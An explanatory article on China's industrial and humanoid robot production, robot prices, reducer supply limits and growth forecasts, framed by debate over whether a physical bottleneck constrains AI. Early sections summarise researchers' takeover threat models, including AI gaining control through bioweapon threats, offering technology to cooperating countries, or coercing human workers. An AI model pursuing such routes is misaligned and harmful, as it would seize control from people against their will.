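# China's robot manufacturing and the physical bottleneck on AI

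## What is the physical-world bottleneck on AI?

The physical-world bottleneck is the claim that a shortage of machines and workers able to do physical work would slow the effects of artificial intelligence (AI), however capable the software becomes. Sceptics raise it against forecasts that AI will soon make the economy grow many times faster than it ever has. It also comes up in debates about AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain lasting control over the world against people's will. Both arguments rest on the fact that mines, factories and power plants need physical labour, which software can't do by itself. Robots could do this work if there were enough of them and they were good enough. China now makes most of the world's humanoid robots and installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, so Chinese manufacturing is the natural place to test the claim.

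### Why robots lag behind software

Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as it has chips for, and it can upgrade them all by loading a better version onto the same chips. But a better design for a robot's hand helps only the robots built afterwards, and a factory has to make each of those from parts. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) argue that even if the abilities of robots jumped overnight, production would take time to catch up.

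An industrial robot is usually a jointed arm in a factory that welds, assembles or moves things. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for robotics terms, defines it as automatically controlled, reprogrammable for different jobs and able to move in at least three axes. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, uses the same definition in its counts (IFR, *Industrial Robots*). In September, IFR (2026) put the number in use worldwide at 5 million.

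A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, typically with two arms with hands, two legs, a torso and a head, according to IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025). IFR says a general-purpose robot with this shape could have an advantage in human surroundings because people have designed them for the human body.

Robots of both kinds move using actuators. An actuator is the unit that drives a joint, usually a motor with gears and sensors. Cheung (2025), in *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware*, compares a humanoid's actuators to muscles. The gears are needed because electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a precision gearbox that trades speed for force. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a hundred turns of the motor turn the joint once, with a hundred times the force, minus losses to friction. According to Cheung, a humanoid usually needs 20 to 30 reducers.

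### Why growth and takeover need physical things

Cheap calculation has not so far produced explosive growth. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the funder Open Philanthropy on AI, gives the example of human computers, people once employed to do arithmetic. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic, but this has not produced billions of times the value of those workers' wages, because the other things production needs did not keep up. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he estimates that each doubling of computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15%, or a fifth of a doubling.

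Shulman expects that fraction to climb towards one or beyond as computers take on more kinds of work. AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost) would be a far broader input than arithmetic, but it would not do the digging, welding and wiring. Research would be limited too, because some fields cannot speed up without new physical equipment for experiments, as Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). AI runs on chips and electricity, so more industry would also mean more AI.

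Davidson and Hadshar add that "many routes to AI takeover" pass through new physical infrastructure under AI control. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, explained why in January 2026 in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Her benchmark is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI joined to enough mines, factories and robots to maintain and expand itself with no human work. Just to keep running, such a system would have to repair power lines and buildings and replace worn-out machines. To grow, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the facilities and power plants to run them. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy themselves.

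This bottleneck limits extinction more than takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly keep robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman lists some routes to takeover that require far fewer machines than building a mechanical army, such as threatening people with bioweapons or offering technology to countries that cooperate.

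### Shulman's case that AI would build its own hands

In a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman described how AI might escape the shortage. His scenario begins after AI has automated most AI research. Software improves first, because each advance can be used on all existing chips at once, and thinking becomes abundant. AI systems then take over equipment that computers can already operate, such as cars and robots, and use it to gather data and learn to control it better.

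When Patel asked whether existing robots had the dexterity for much physical labour, Shulman answered that there also weren't many robots, and that hands were probably the scarcest part. He argued that manufacturers make robot hands in small, expensive batches partly because nobody has had software good enough to use them.

People would fill the gap at first. A worker with no training could wear a headset and a smartphone while an AI system watched through the camera and explained each movement. Shulman said that even in an advanced factory, workers spend only a limited part of their paid time on manual motion and the rest on looking and deciding. If AI did the looking and deciding, they could do much more manual work, and office workers could join them. He compared humanity to the stock of chips already in service, because new software could put billions of underused hands to work at once.

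Those hands would build robots, and Shulman suggested using the car industry's factories. At the time, the industry made over 60 million cars a year, for revenue of more than $2 trillion, while makers of industrial robots sold hundreds of thousands of machines for tens of billions of dollars. He estimated that, by weight, car plants could make a billion human-sized robots a year instead. The arithmetic is right, since 60 million cars at around 1.5 tonnes each weigh 90 million tonnes, or 90 kilograms for each of a billion robots. But Shulman noted that high-end robots are worth more per kilogram than cars, and the weight of cars produced is little guide to how many precision reducers the industry could make. As a precedent for the conversion, he cited the United States in the Second World War, when civilian industry switched to military production over several years.

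Once there were nearly as many robots as people, working day and night, human physical labor would matter much less. Robots and factories would make more robots and factories, and Shulman estimates that the stock would double in less than a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has since made a similar argument. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary, he expects superintelligent AI to be limited by its inability to affect the physical world directly, and then to put extensive resources into robotics and convert the car factories.

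In the later interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman argues that construction could speed up a hundredfold or a thousandfold, since it already has. Some 10 million early humans made stone axes, and 8 billion people now make an enormous quantity of everything. People readily accept that more workers build more power plants, and he sees no reason to be more suspicious of the same claim about robots. Planning fights in New York or San Francisco don't change his mind, given how fast cities have gone up in China and Dubai. His argument answers the worry that the totals sound absurd reasonably well, but it assumes that everything construction needs can grow along with the number of builders.

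### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar turned this line of thought into a rough timetable. They define an "industrial explosion" as accelerating growth of physical output once automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, and divide it into three stages.

The first stage is AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work under detailed instruction from AI systems. Sensors on workers would let AI give advice in real time, redesign whole production processes and coordinate large projects. This stage needs no advance in robotics, so it could come early and spread quickly where workers and regulators allowed it. The gains would then level off, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that output would rise about tenfold.

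Autonomous robot factories come next, as robots gradually take over the remaining manual jobs. A whole network of factories copies itself, with some machines making parts for the machines that make other parts, until the network can produce everything in it. A single robot would probably never build a copy of itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoids, because most of today's equipment suits human operators. Later designs would drop the human shape wherever another shape worked better.

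The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. The reasoning is that small things reproduce faster, as bacteria do, partly because they have more surface for their volume and can take in material more quickly. This is the most speculative part of the scheme. Shulman acknowledged to Patel that whether artificial chemistry of this kind would work is controversial, and he preferred not to rest his argument on it. If it worked and came early, the supply of ordinary robots would matter much less.

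According to Forethought, all of this would begin later than the growth of AI capability because physical tasks are harder to automate. They are more varied than, say, AI research tasks. Office work produces documents and meeting notes that developers can train AI on, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect. Purely digital tasks also avoid the practical difficulties of working in real surroundings.

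Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to be slower at first as well as later. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Together, these double what a dollar of AI can do about every eight months. They guess that robot technology doubles every one to four years, which is slower even at the fast end of the range. Copying widens the gap, because a developer could run millions of copies of a new AI system immediately, while even a perfect humanoid design would take years to reach its millionth unit.

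### Four claims inside one objection

People who say that the physical world will hold AI back may mean that factories can't make enough robots, or that robots can't do the work however many are built. They may also mean that industry will run short of other inputs, such as power, metals and chips, or that people will still have to keep the whole production chain running. Any one of these could be true without the others.

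Manufacturing scale directly addresses only the claim that too few robots can be made. A country able to produce ten million humanoids a year would have gone a long way towards overcoming that shortage, but it would still need to give them better hands and find copper and electricity for the factories where they would work. Estimates of how long the shortage would last differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human-like abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. In Shulman's scenario, converted car plants would reach that scale much sooner.

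Denain and Rivière observe that most humanoids today do little that is useful, and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) warn that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may prove brittle in use, so videos are a poor guide to what robots can do.

Cotra leans towards blaming the robots' control software, while Lee puts more weight on their bodies, especially the hands and the cost of repairs. If software is the problem, an update could make an idle fleet useful almost overnight, and a country that had already built millions of robots would have a large head start. But much of that fleet might be useless if the problem is the hardware.

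The number of robots at work also depends on how long each one lasts. Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. The number at work settles at yearly output multiplied by working life. A plant making a million robots a year therefore sustains 5 million if each lasts five years, but fewer than 20,000 if each lasts a week and nobody repairs it.

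Even if robots were excellent and plentiful, shortages of other inputs could still limit growth. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* makes this argument against Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written of self-replicating robot factories spreading across the Nevada desert. It argues that the factories would need materials, that more robots would have to mine and move those materials, and that those robots would need factories too. No one can scale up an advanced product without scaling up every component that goes into it. Shulman likewise told Patel that any necessary input AI cannot supply eventually becomes a bottleneck. Forethought leaves resource limits out of its basic growth calculation for simplicity, but concedes that a single type of equipment that was slow to get cheaper could hold back the rest. The disagreement is about which inputs would run short and how soon substitutes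 would be found.

The remaining bottleneck is human labor. Cotra notes in another Planned Obsolescence post that removing all human workers would cut output by 100% in every major sector today. Tractors and harvesters, for example, help farmers grow more but can't grow anything without people. Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, but people would still have to do the rest at scattered sites, such as a mine in Chile. Much of what workers know also isn't in any textbook. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra answers that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on that kind of knowledge, and that sufficiently capable AI could recover the rest by trial and error. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within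 10 years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20.

A continuing need for human workers also affects growth and AI takeover differently. An economy can grow very fast with people doing the jobs that haven't been automated, provided enough people are willing to take them. Shulman's account relies on this in its early phase. An AI system acting against people's wishes would have to persuade, coerce or replace its workers.

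## How many robots and robot parts does China make?

China makes hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but it probably made fewer than 15,000 humanoids in 2025. Any large fleet would have to grow from that base. Published counts sometimes differ by a factor of two or three, usually because sources differ on what to include.

### Industrial robots

Factories in China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54% of the world's total, according to IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025) reports that the country then had 2,027,000 industrial robots at work. Japan, in second place, had less than a quarter as many.

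In 2025, the latest year with figures, China installed 354,000 robots, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The United States installed almost 38,500 and Japan about 36,200, so China installed more than nine times as many as either. Adding the new robots to the 2024 stock, and allowing for some retirements, gives roughly 2.3 million at work in China by the end of 2025.

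Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of those 354,000 robots, or 55%, and foreign companies supplied the rest. The Chinese share fell from 57% because foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27% and Chinese makers' sales by only 15%, according to Popa (2026) in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. Over the longer term, the Chinese share has risen. A decade ago China imported nearly three quarters of its robots, according to Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

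Foreign companies do best in industries that automated early. In 2024 Chinese firms supplied 31% of the robots bought by China's car industry, 59% in electronics, 80% in food and drink, and reportedly all of them in textiles. Grant-Chapman and colleagues take this as an early sign that Chinese firms are reaching new markets first. The 2025 figures weaken that reading, because installations fell by 37% in food and drink and by 92% in textiles, while carmakers, who mostly buy foreign robots, installed 38% more. That shift may also explain why foreign suppliers gained market share.

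Production figures are higher than either of these counts. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report from a German institute that studies China, puts the country's yearly output at 556,000 industrial robots. Exports and foreign brands' factories in China could account for part of the gap. But the IFR counted only 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, and it still describes Japan as the predominant robot-making country, so the output figure almost certainly includes machines that the IFR would leave out. The IFR's 195,000 is a safer guide to what Chinese companies make, although it omits their exports. Even that number may be somewhat high, since Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that buyers can exaggerate their purchases to collect subsidies.

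The two million industrial robots matter to the physical bottleneck on AI mainly as part of the equipment that would make other robots. They can't substitute for general workers, since a welding arm in a car plant can't mine copper.

### Why robot-density figures conflict

Robot density is the number of industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* gave China a density of 470 for 2023, which put it third in the world, ahead of Germany and Japan. For 2024, the IFR gave China a density of 166 and ranked it 22nd. The figure fell even though China had more robots, because the IFR had changed its count of manufacturing workers.

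The blog post *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, by ameliakmichael, had already found the problem by working backwards from the IFR's numbers. If 1.76 million robots amount to 470 per 10,000 workers, the workforce is about 37 million. China's statistical yearbook has a similar figure, 35.8 million, for manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units". That category dates from the planned economy and leaves out private and rural companies, which now employ most of the workers. An official census for 2023 found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed. Dividing by the 105 million employees lowers the density to 167 robots per 10,000.

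The IFR's new figure of 166 is a near-perfect match partly by coincidence. It refers to 2024, when China had 2,027,000 robots, so it implies about 122 million workers. The IFR therefore seems to count the self-employed as well. Without them, the 2024 density would be about 193.

On any of these corrected figures, China has fewer robots per 10,000 workers than the United States, at 307, and far fewer than South Korea, at 1,220. In *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026), Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomes the correction and says that people will have to rethink how they see China as a robot power on some measures. The correction doesn't change China's ability to build a fleet, which depends on total output rather than output per worker. The low density does mean that Chinese factories have room for many more robots.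 At South Korea's density, a workforce of 122 million would have about 15 million robots, three times the number in use worldwide.

### Humanoids

*China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 97% of the world total. The shipment figure comes from an August announcement by an industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100. In October, an official at China's industry ministry said the country had produced more than 40,000 humanoids "by the end of June" and forecast more than 100,000 for 2026 as a whole (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

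Another count for the same six months is less than half as large. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide, up from 5,100 a year earlier. The two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about 8,400 and 5,900. If China shipped more than 40,000, its other makers must have shipped over 25,000. That would be surprising, even though China has around 150 humanoid companies. UBTECH, one of the best known, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in all of 2025 and ended the year able to make about 6,000 a year, according to China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

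The ministry's figure may be higher than TechNode's because it is a running total. The official said that by the end of June China had developed more than 400 humanoid models, with production exceeding 40,000. The number of models is clearly a running total, and the production figure may be one too. Denain and Rivière find that output has been doubling every six months, which implies that the world had made about 21,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, perhaps 18,000 of them in China. A running total of 40,000 would then leave about 22,000 for the first half of 2026, which is close to TechNode's count.

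There is some evidence against this. The 100,000 forecast is for 2026 alone, so a half-year figure would be natural beside it, and the committee explicitly described its 40,000 as first-half shipments. But it did not disclose how it counted them, and it could have mistaken a running total for a half-year one. First-half shipments of around 20,000 seem more likely, though 40,000 could still be correct under a very broad definition of "humanoid".

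Much of the disagreement about 2025 figures comes from differing definitions. An IFR press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) covers only full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) and leaves out those for research and entertainment. The IFR also excludes consumer, military and medical models, according to Yicai's *2025年全球售出约7000台人形机器人* (2026). GGII, a Chinese data firm cited in China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), counts shipments of Chinese humanoids in general, while MERICS gives a figure for Chinese production.

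| Period | What the count covers | Humanoids | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | World sales, full-size, commercial and professional use | About 7,000 | IFR, in LiveNews.co.nz |
| 2025 | Chinese production | 12,800 | MERICS |
| 2025 | Chinese shipments | 14,400 | GGII, in China Daily |
| 2025 | World production | About 16,000 | Denain and Rivière |
| First half of 2026 | World shipments | About 19,100 | TechNode |
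| First half of 2026 | Chinese shipments | More than 40,000 | Committee of 100, in Tao and Zhang |

More than half of the humanoids made in 2025 therefore seem to fall outside the IFR's definition, because they were small or buyers wanted them for research or shows. The 7,000 figure is probably the best starting point for anyone interested in robots that could replace workers.

Counts of humanoids also depend on how closely a robot must resemble a person to qualify. MERICS describes as a humanoid a six-armed machine that the appliance maker Midea put to work at its washing-machine plant in Wuxi. At the Beijing conference where the committee presented its report, one exhibitor offered a humanoid upper body on a chassis that climbs walls. A count could reasonably include or leave out either machine.

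The totals also depend on when a robot is counted. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215, partly because some customers had not yet formally accepted theirs. These gaps are small, but orders are weaker evidence of working robots than shipments are, and start-ups looking for investors have an incentive to advertise large orders.

The forecasts for 2026 vary just as much. TechNode reports a projection of 60,000 humanoids for the whole world, Bank of America expects 90,000, and GGII expects Chinese output of more than 100,000 and possibly 200,000. If China made only about 20,000 in the first half, it would need to make another 80,000 in the second to meet the ministry's forecast. Even at 100,000 a year, it would take at least a thousand years to build the 100 million or more that Lee has in mind when he imagines AI managing without people.

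### Four-legged robots, drones and wheeled robots

Other kinds of robot are much more common than humanoids. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Including humanoids, the total is almost 50 million machines.

These are world totals, but one Chinese company, Unitree, has about 40% of the market for four-legged robots. That works out at more than 30,000 machines a year, between five and six times its output of humanoids. Its experience with them should carry over fairly directly to humanoids, since four-legged robots also have motors and gears in their joints and have to keep their balance. According to Grant-Chapman and colleagues, many leading humanoid companies also develop other kinds of robot, and much of the software for perceiving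 space and planning tasks suits all of them.

Experience making vacuum cleaners is less useful for building humanoids. A vacuum cleaner has wheels instead of legs and no arm, so it needs none of the precision joints that make a humanoid hard to build. The 33 million vacuum cleaners still show that manufacturers can make self-steering machines with motors, batteries and sensors by the tens of millions when the design is simple and people want to buy them.

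Humanoid counts can also understate the number of useful robots, because much physical work doesn't require a human shape. A robot on wheels can move a crate across a warehouse, for example. Companies around the world bought 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, according to the IFR, about 17 for every full-size humanoid in its figures.

### What the robots cost

The cheapest humanoids now cost about as much as a good laptop. In June 2026 China Daily reported a price of 9,998 yuan (about $1,500) for the Bumi, a consumer model from Noetix Robotics. Unitree's R1 started at 26,900 yuan (about $4,000), and Astribot's T1, an industrial model, at 89,900 yuan (about $13,000). The cheapest four-legged robots sell for about $1,600.

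The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 yuan in the first three quarters of 2025. Guo Tao, a researcher at a Chinese consultancy, credits cheaper Chinese parts and larger production runs, which spread the cost of development over more robots. But an average price also falls when a company starts selling smaller and simpler models, so the price of any particular model may have fallen less than the average.

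Robots for factory work can still be very expensive. In 2025, UBTECH earned about 820 million yuan from its 1,079 full-size humanoids and related services, or about 760,000 yuan per robot. MERICS puts the usual price of an industrial humanoid in China at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan.

MERICS also cites a calculation by the brokerage Guotai Securities that a humanoid would have to cost no more than 160,000 yuan to pay for itself in two years, since a worker costs about 80,000 yuan a year. The T1's starting price is well below that. But the calculation assumes that one robot replaces one worker, and UBTECH's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. At half the output, the limit drops to 80,000 yuan, which is less than the T1's starting price. Maintenance and electricity would lower the limit further.

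Chinese models are nonetheless cheap by international standards. MERICS puts the price of Unitree's G1 at about €11,650, compared with €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus and more than €120,000 for Boston Dynamics' Atlas. The G1 is much smaller than the Atlas, which explains part of the price difference between them.

### Parts from the car and electronics industries

An electric car contains many of the parts a robot needs, including batteries, motors and cameras. Some also have lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Chinese companies have reused these parts in robots with fairly little change. The carmaker GAC uses batteries from its electric-vehicle business in its GoMate robot, and XPeng's Iron robot navigates with sensors and algorithms from self-driving cars.

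Carmakers also buy robots. In Xinhua's *China rising as global robotics powerhouse, industry leader says* (2026), the IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, describes an April visit to XPeng's factory, where robots help build the cars. XPeng is also developing its own four-legged and humanoid robots. It can test them on its own production lines and, if they work, be their first buyer.

The electronics industry plays a similar role. It bought 96,400 industrial robots in China in 2025, more than any other industry. The phone makers Huawei and Xiaomi are developing humanoids. The industry also makes far more cameras and small motion sensors than robots would need. The world produces about 7 billion cameras a year, according to Denain and Rivière, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them.

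Buying parts that other industries already make in bulk keeps costs down. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States. MERICS says that China controls 63% of the key companies in the global supply chain for humanoid parts. This figure counts companies, so it shows little about how many parts they make or how good those parts are.

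Having suppliers close together also saves time. Suppose an engineer finds that a robot's knee overheats. The fix may need a different motor, a new gearbox to fit it and a new housing around both. Someone has to make samples of each part, test them in the robot and send corrections back to the suppliers, usually more than once. If parts take two weeks to arrive, five rounds mean ten weeks of waiting. With suppliers across town, the wait might be less than a week in total. Denain and Rivière write that Chinese reducer makers are in the same manufacturing clusters as robot assemblers and final customers, so they can revise a design far faster than their more scattered Japanese competitors. The advantage should be largest while designs are still changing every few months, as they are for humanoids.

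Some companies make the parts themselves. Unitree says it develops and manufactures more than 90% of its core components, including motors, reducers and lidar. Not every Chinese maker can do this, and the industry still buys its best precision screws and much of its computing hardware from abroad. Car and phone manufacturing also does little to help supply precision reducers, which would run short well before batteries or cameras.

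## How fast could robot production grow if demand surged?

Denain and Rivière estimate that if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, the world could probably be making a few million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 10 million. They looked at past surges in production and at the factories and parts that a robot boom would need. Some other forecasters think a billion a year is possible within five years.

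Denain and Rivière imagine a demand shock, a sudden jump in how many robots buyers want. Billions of people do physical work, so a robot that could replace a worker at a fraction of the cost would sell as fast as factories could make it, and money would hardly limit production. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and mostly leave out the possibility that robots would help build more robots.

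### Growth before any surge

Production of the main types of robot is already growing, at very different rates. The doubling times below come from Denain and Rivière, and the yearly growth rates are calculated from them.

| Type of robot | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Output multiplies each year by |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 6 months | 4 |
| Four-legged robots | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Drones | 33 months | 1.3 |
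| Wheeled robots | 42 months | 1.2 |
| Robotic arms | 98 months | 1.1 |

If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière put little trust in that number. It is far easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million, and today's buyers mostly want humanoids for research or marketing. But humanoid makers still have easy improvements to make, because demand hasn't yet required them to invest much in automated production lines.

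The trend for four-legged robots is a better guide because it starts from a larger base and customers use the machines for inspection and security. Robotic arms show that even an old industry can speed up again. Their production had long been flat before the growth of Chinese manufacturing made it rise again in the 2010s.

### What happened in wartime

To see how much a shock can speed up production growth, Denain and Rivière compared how fast production of several complex goods grew before and after a war changed demand. The last column divides the growth rate after the change by the rate before it.

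| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

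They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 times a year, based on the cases they consider most comparable. The range excludes rubber, which started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry despite enormous government spending, and drones, the slowest case at 1.32 times a year. The drone figure is puzzling because the war in Ukraine took production of these small, camera-guided aircraft from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year, which looks much faster.

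Output of four-legged robots already multiplies by 2.3 each year. If a demand surge made that multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times as large, output would multiply by 3.2 to 5.1 each year, doubling about every five to seven months (Denain and Rivière give five to eight). For drones, arms and wheeled robots, they estimate that a surge would shorten the doubling time to 10 to 16 months.

For humanoids, they assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 a year. Output would then grow 2.5-fold each year, and a shock would raise this to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years, production would be 44 to 170 times larger, or roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

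Wars are an uncertain precedent for a robot boom. Governments at war can order a car company to make tanks, but companies in a commercial boom wouldn't be under such orders unless a state chose to issue them. However, robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, so companies would have stronger reasons to solve each shortage quickly.

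### Building and staffing the factories

A company can put up a factory building fairly quickly, but setting up the production line is the larger job because engineers have to install and test precision equipment, work out the process and train staff. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from breaking ground to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière treat it as one of the better guides to how quickly a humanoid factory could be built, since assembling a car is more like assembling a humanoid than most factory work is. New factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months, but Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

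Western companies could save time by refitting car plants to make robots. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from combustion-engine to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, and Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting usually takes 6 to 10 months. Refitting would help less in China, where a company can build a new factory just as quickly.

Denain and Rivière estimate the number of factories needed from RoboFab, Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot humanoid plant in the United States. Agility's target is 10,000 robots a year. At 60% of that, the plant would make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, close to a car plant's 0.1 cars per square foot. Making ten million humanoids a year at that rate would take about 110 million square feet, or 10 square kilometres. They compare this to 20 of Tesla's largest factories and estimate that 40,000 people could build the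 factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

These figures may be much too low. RoboFab was making only about 150 to 500 robots a year at the time, so the figures depend on output per square foot rising at least twelvefold. Agility also plans to employ 500 people there, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 workers. Larger factories should need fewer workers per square foot. But even 800,000 would be less than 1% of China's 105 million manufacturing employees, so a shortage of assembly workers is unlikely to hold China back.

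### The reducer ceiling

Final assembly is no use without parts, and precision reducers are the closest to running out. Humanoids use three main kinds. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and compact strain wave reducers suit wrists and fingers. Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each kind by the number in a fairly simple humanoid:

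| Kind of reducer | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids possible per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

Every robot needs all three, so the lowest figure sets the limit, at about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made worldwide in 2025. This limit is generous because it assumes all of these gearboxes go to humanoids, when other machines use them too.

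Better hands would reduce the number of humanoids that current reducer production could support. By Denain and Rivière's count, Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and they think such designs could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If each humanoid needed 18 planetary reducers instead of 6, the 3 million made each year would be enough for only about 167,000 robots.

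In practice, the extra gearboxes would be small ones for fingers, so planetary reducers might not be the kind that ran short. The simple humanoid has 22 reducers. If that number tripled to 66 and all the added ones were strain wave reducers, each robot would need 56 strain wave reducers, and 12 million of them would be enough for about 214,000 humanoids. The ceiling is about the same, and it could be lower because existing factories may not be able to make strain wave reducers small enough for fingers.

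How close China is to a ceiling of 167,000 depends on which forecast is right. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese shipments of 50,000 humanoids in 2026, according to *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026). The industry ministry forecast 100,000, and the data firm GGII's upper figure of 200,000 would exceed the ceiling. The lowest forecast looks the most realistic, since the research firm IDC counted just over 19,000 Chinese humanoids in the first half of the year, as reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). But if output doubled every six months, it would grow from 50,000 in 2026 to 200,000 in 2027, so a move to complex hands could make reducers scarce quite soon.

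Manufacturers could avoid some of this by keeping the hands simple. Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

Several other parts would run short a little later. The world makes enough torque sensors and high-resolution encoders (which measure a joint's position) for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, enough planetary roller screws for 1.5 million and enough servo motors for 4.5 million. Public data on these parts is poor, so Denain and Rivière think the true limits are probably higher. Still, making 10 million humanoids a year would require expanding several supply chains at once.

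### How quickly reducer makers could expand

Precision reducers are much easier to make than chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres and the factories don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière conclude from makers' current plans that output should reach at least twice today's level by 2028 and four times by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

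Chinese makers' recent results suggest the lower figures may be too low. Leaderdrive, the country's largest maker of strain wave reducers for robots, sold 425,000 in 2025, up 72.5% from 2024, according to 中财网's *人形机器人量产加速 绿的谐波龙头优势全面爆发* (2026). Its sales have grown by about 42% a year over three years. At that rate, they would be almost six times as large by 2030, even without a surge in demand. However, Leaderdrive may be growing faster than the industry as a whole.

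Leaderdrive also used only 68% of its capacity in 2025, so it could have made about 200,000 more reducers with its existing machines. Zhongda Leader, which makes all three kinds, is expanding its capacity even though its profit fell by 40% in the first half of 2026. 中财网's *中大力德全品类减速器突破 人形机器人放量在即* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to rising costs and pressure on the prices of reducers and joint units. Prices don't usually come under pressure when a part is scarce. Producers would therefore hit the reducer ceiling after a surge, but it isn't what keeps humanoid output low today.

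The broker's report on Leaderdrive raises doubt about the ceiling. It estimates demand for strain wave reducers in Chinese robots at only 1.4 million in 2025, rising to 20.7 million in 2030. China installs more than half of the world's industrial robots, so either most of the 12 million strain wave reducers that Denain and Rivière count go into other products, or their figure is too high. If it is too high, strain wave reducers could run out before the other two kinds.

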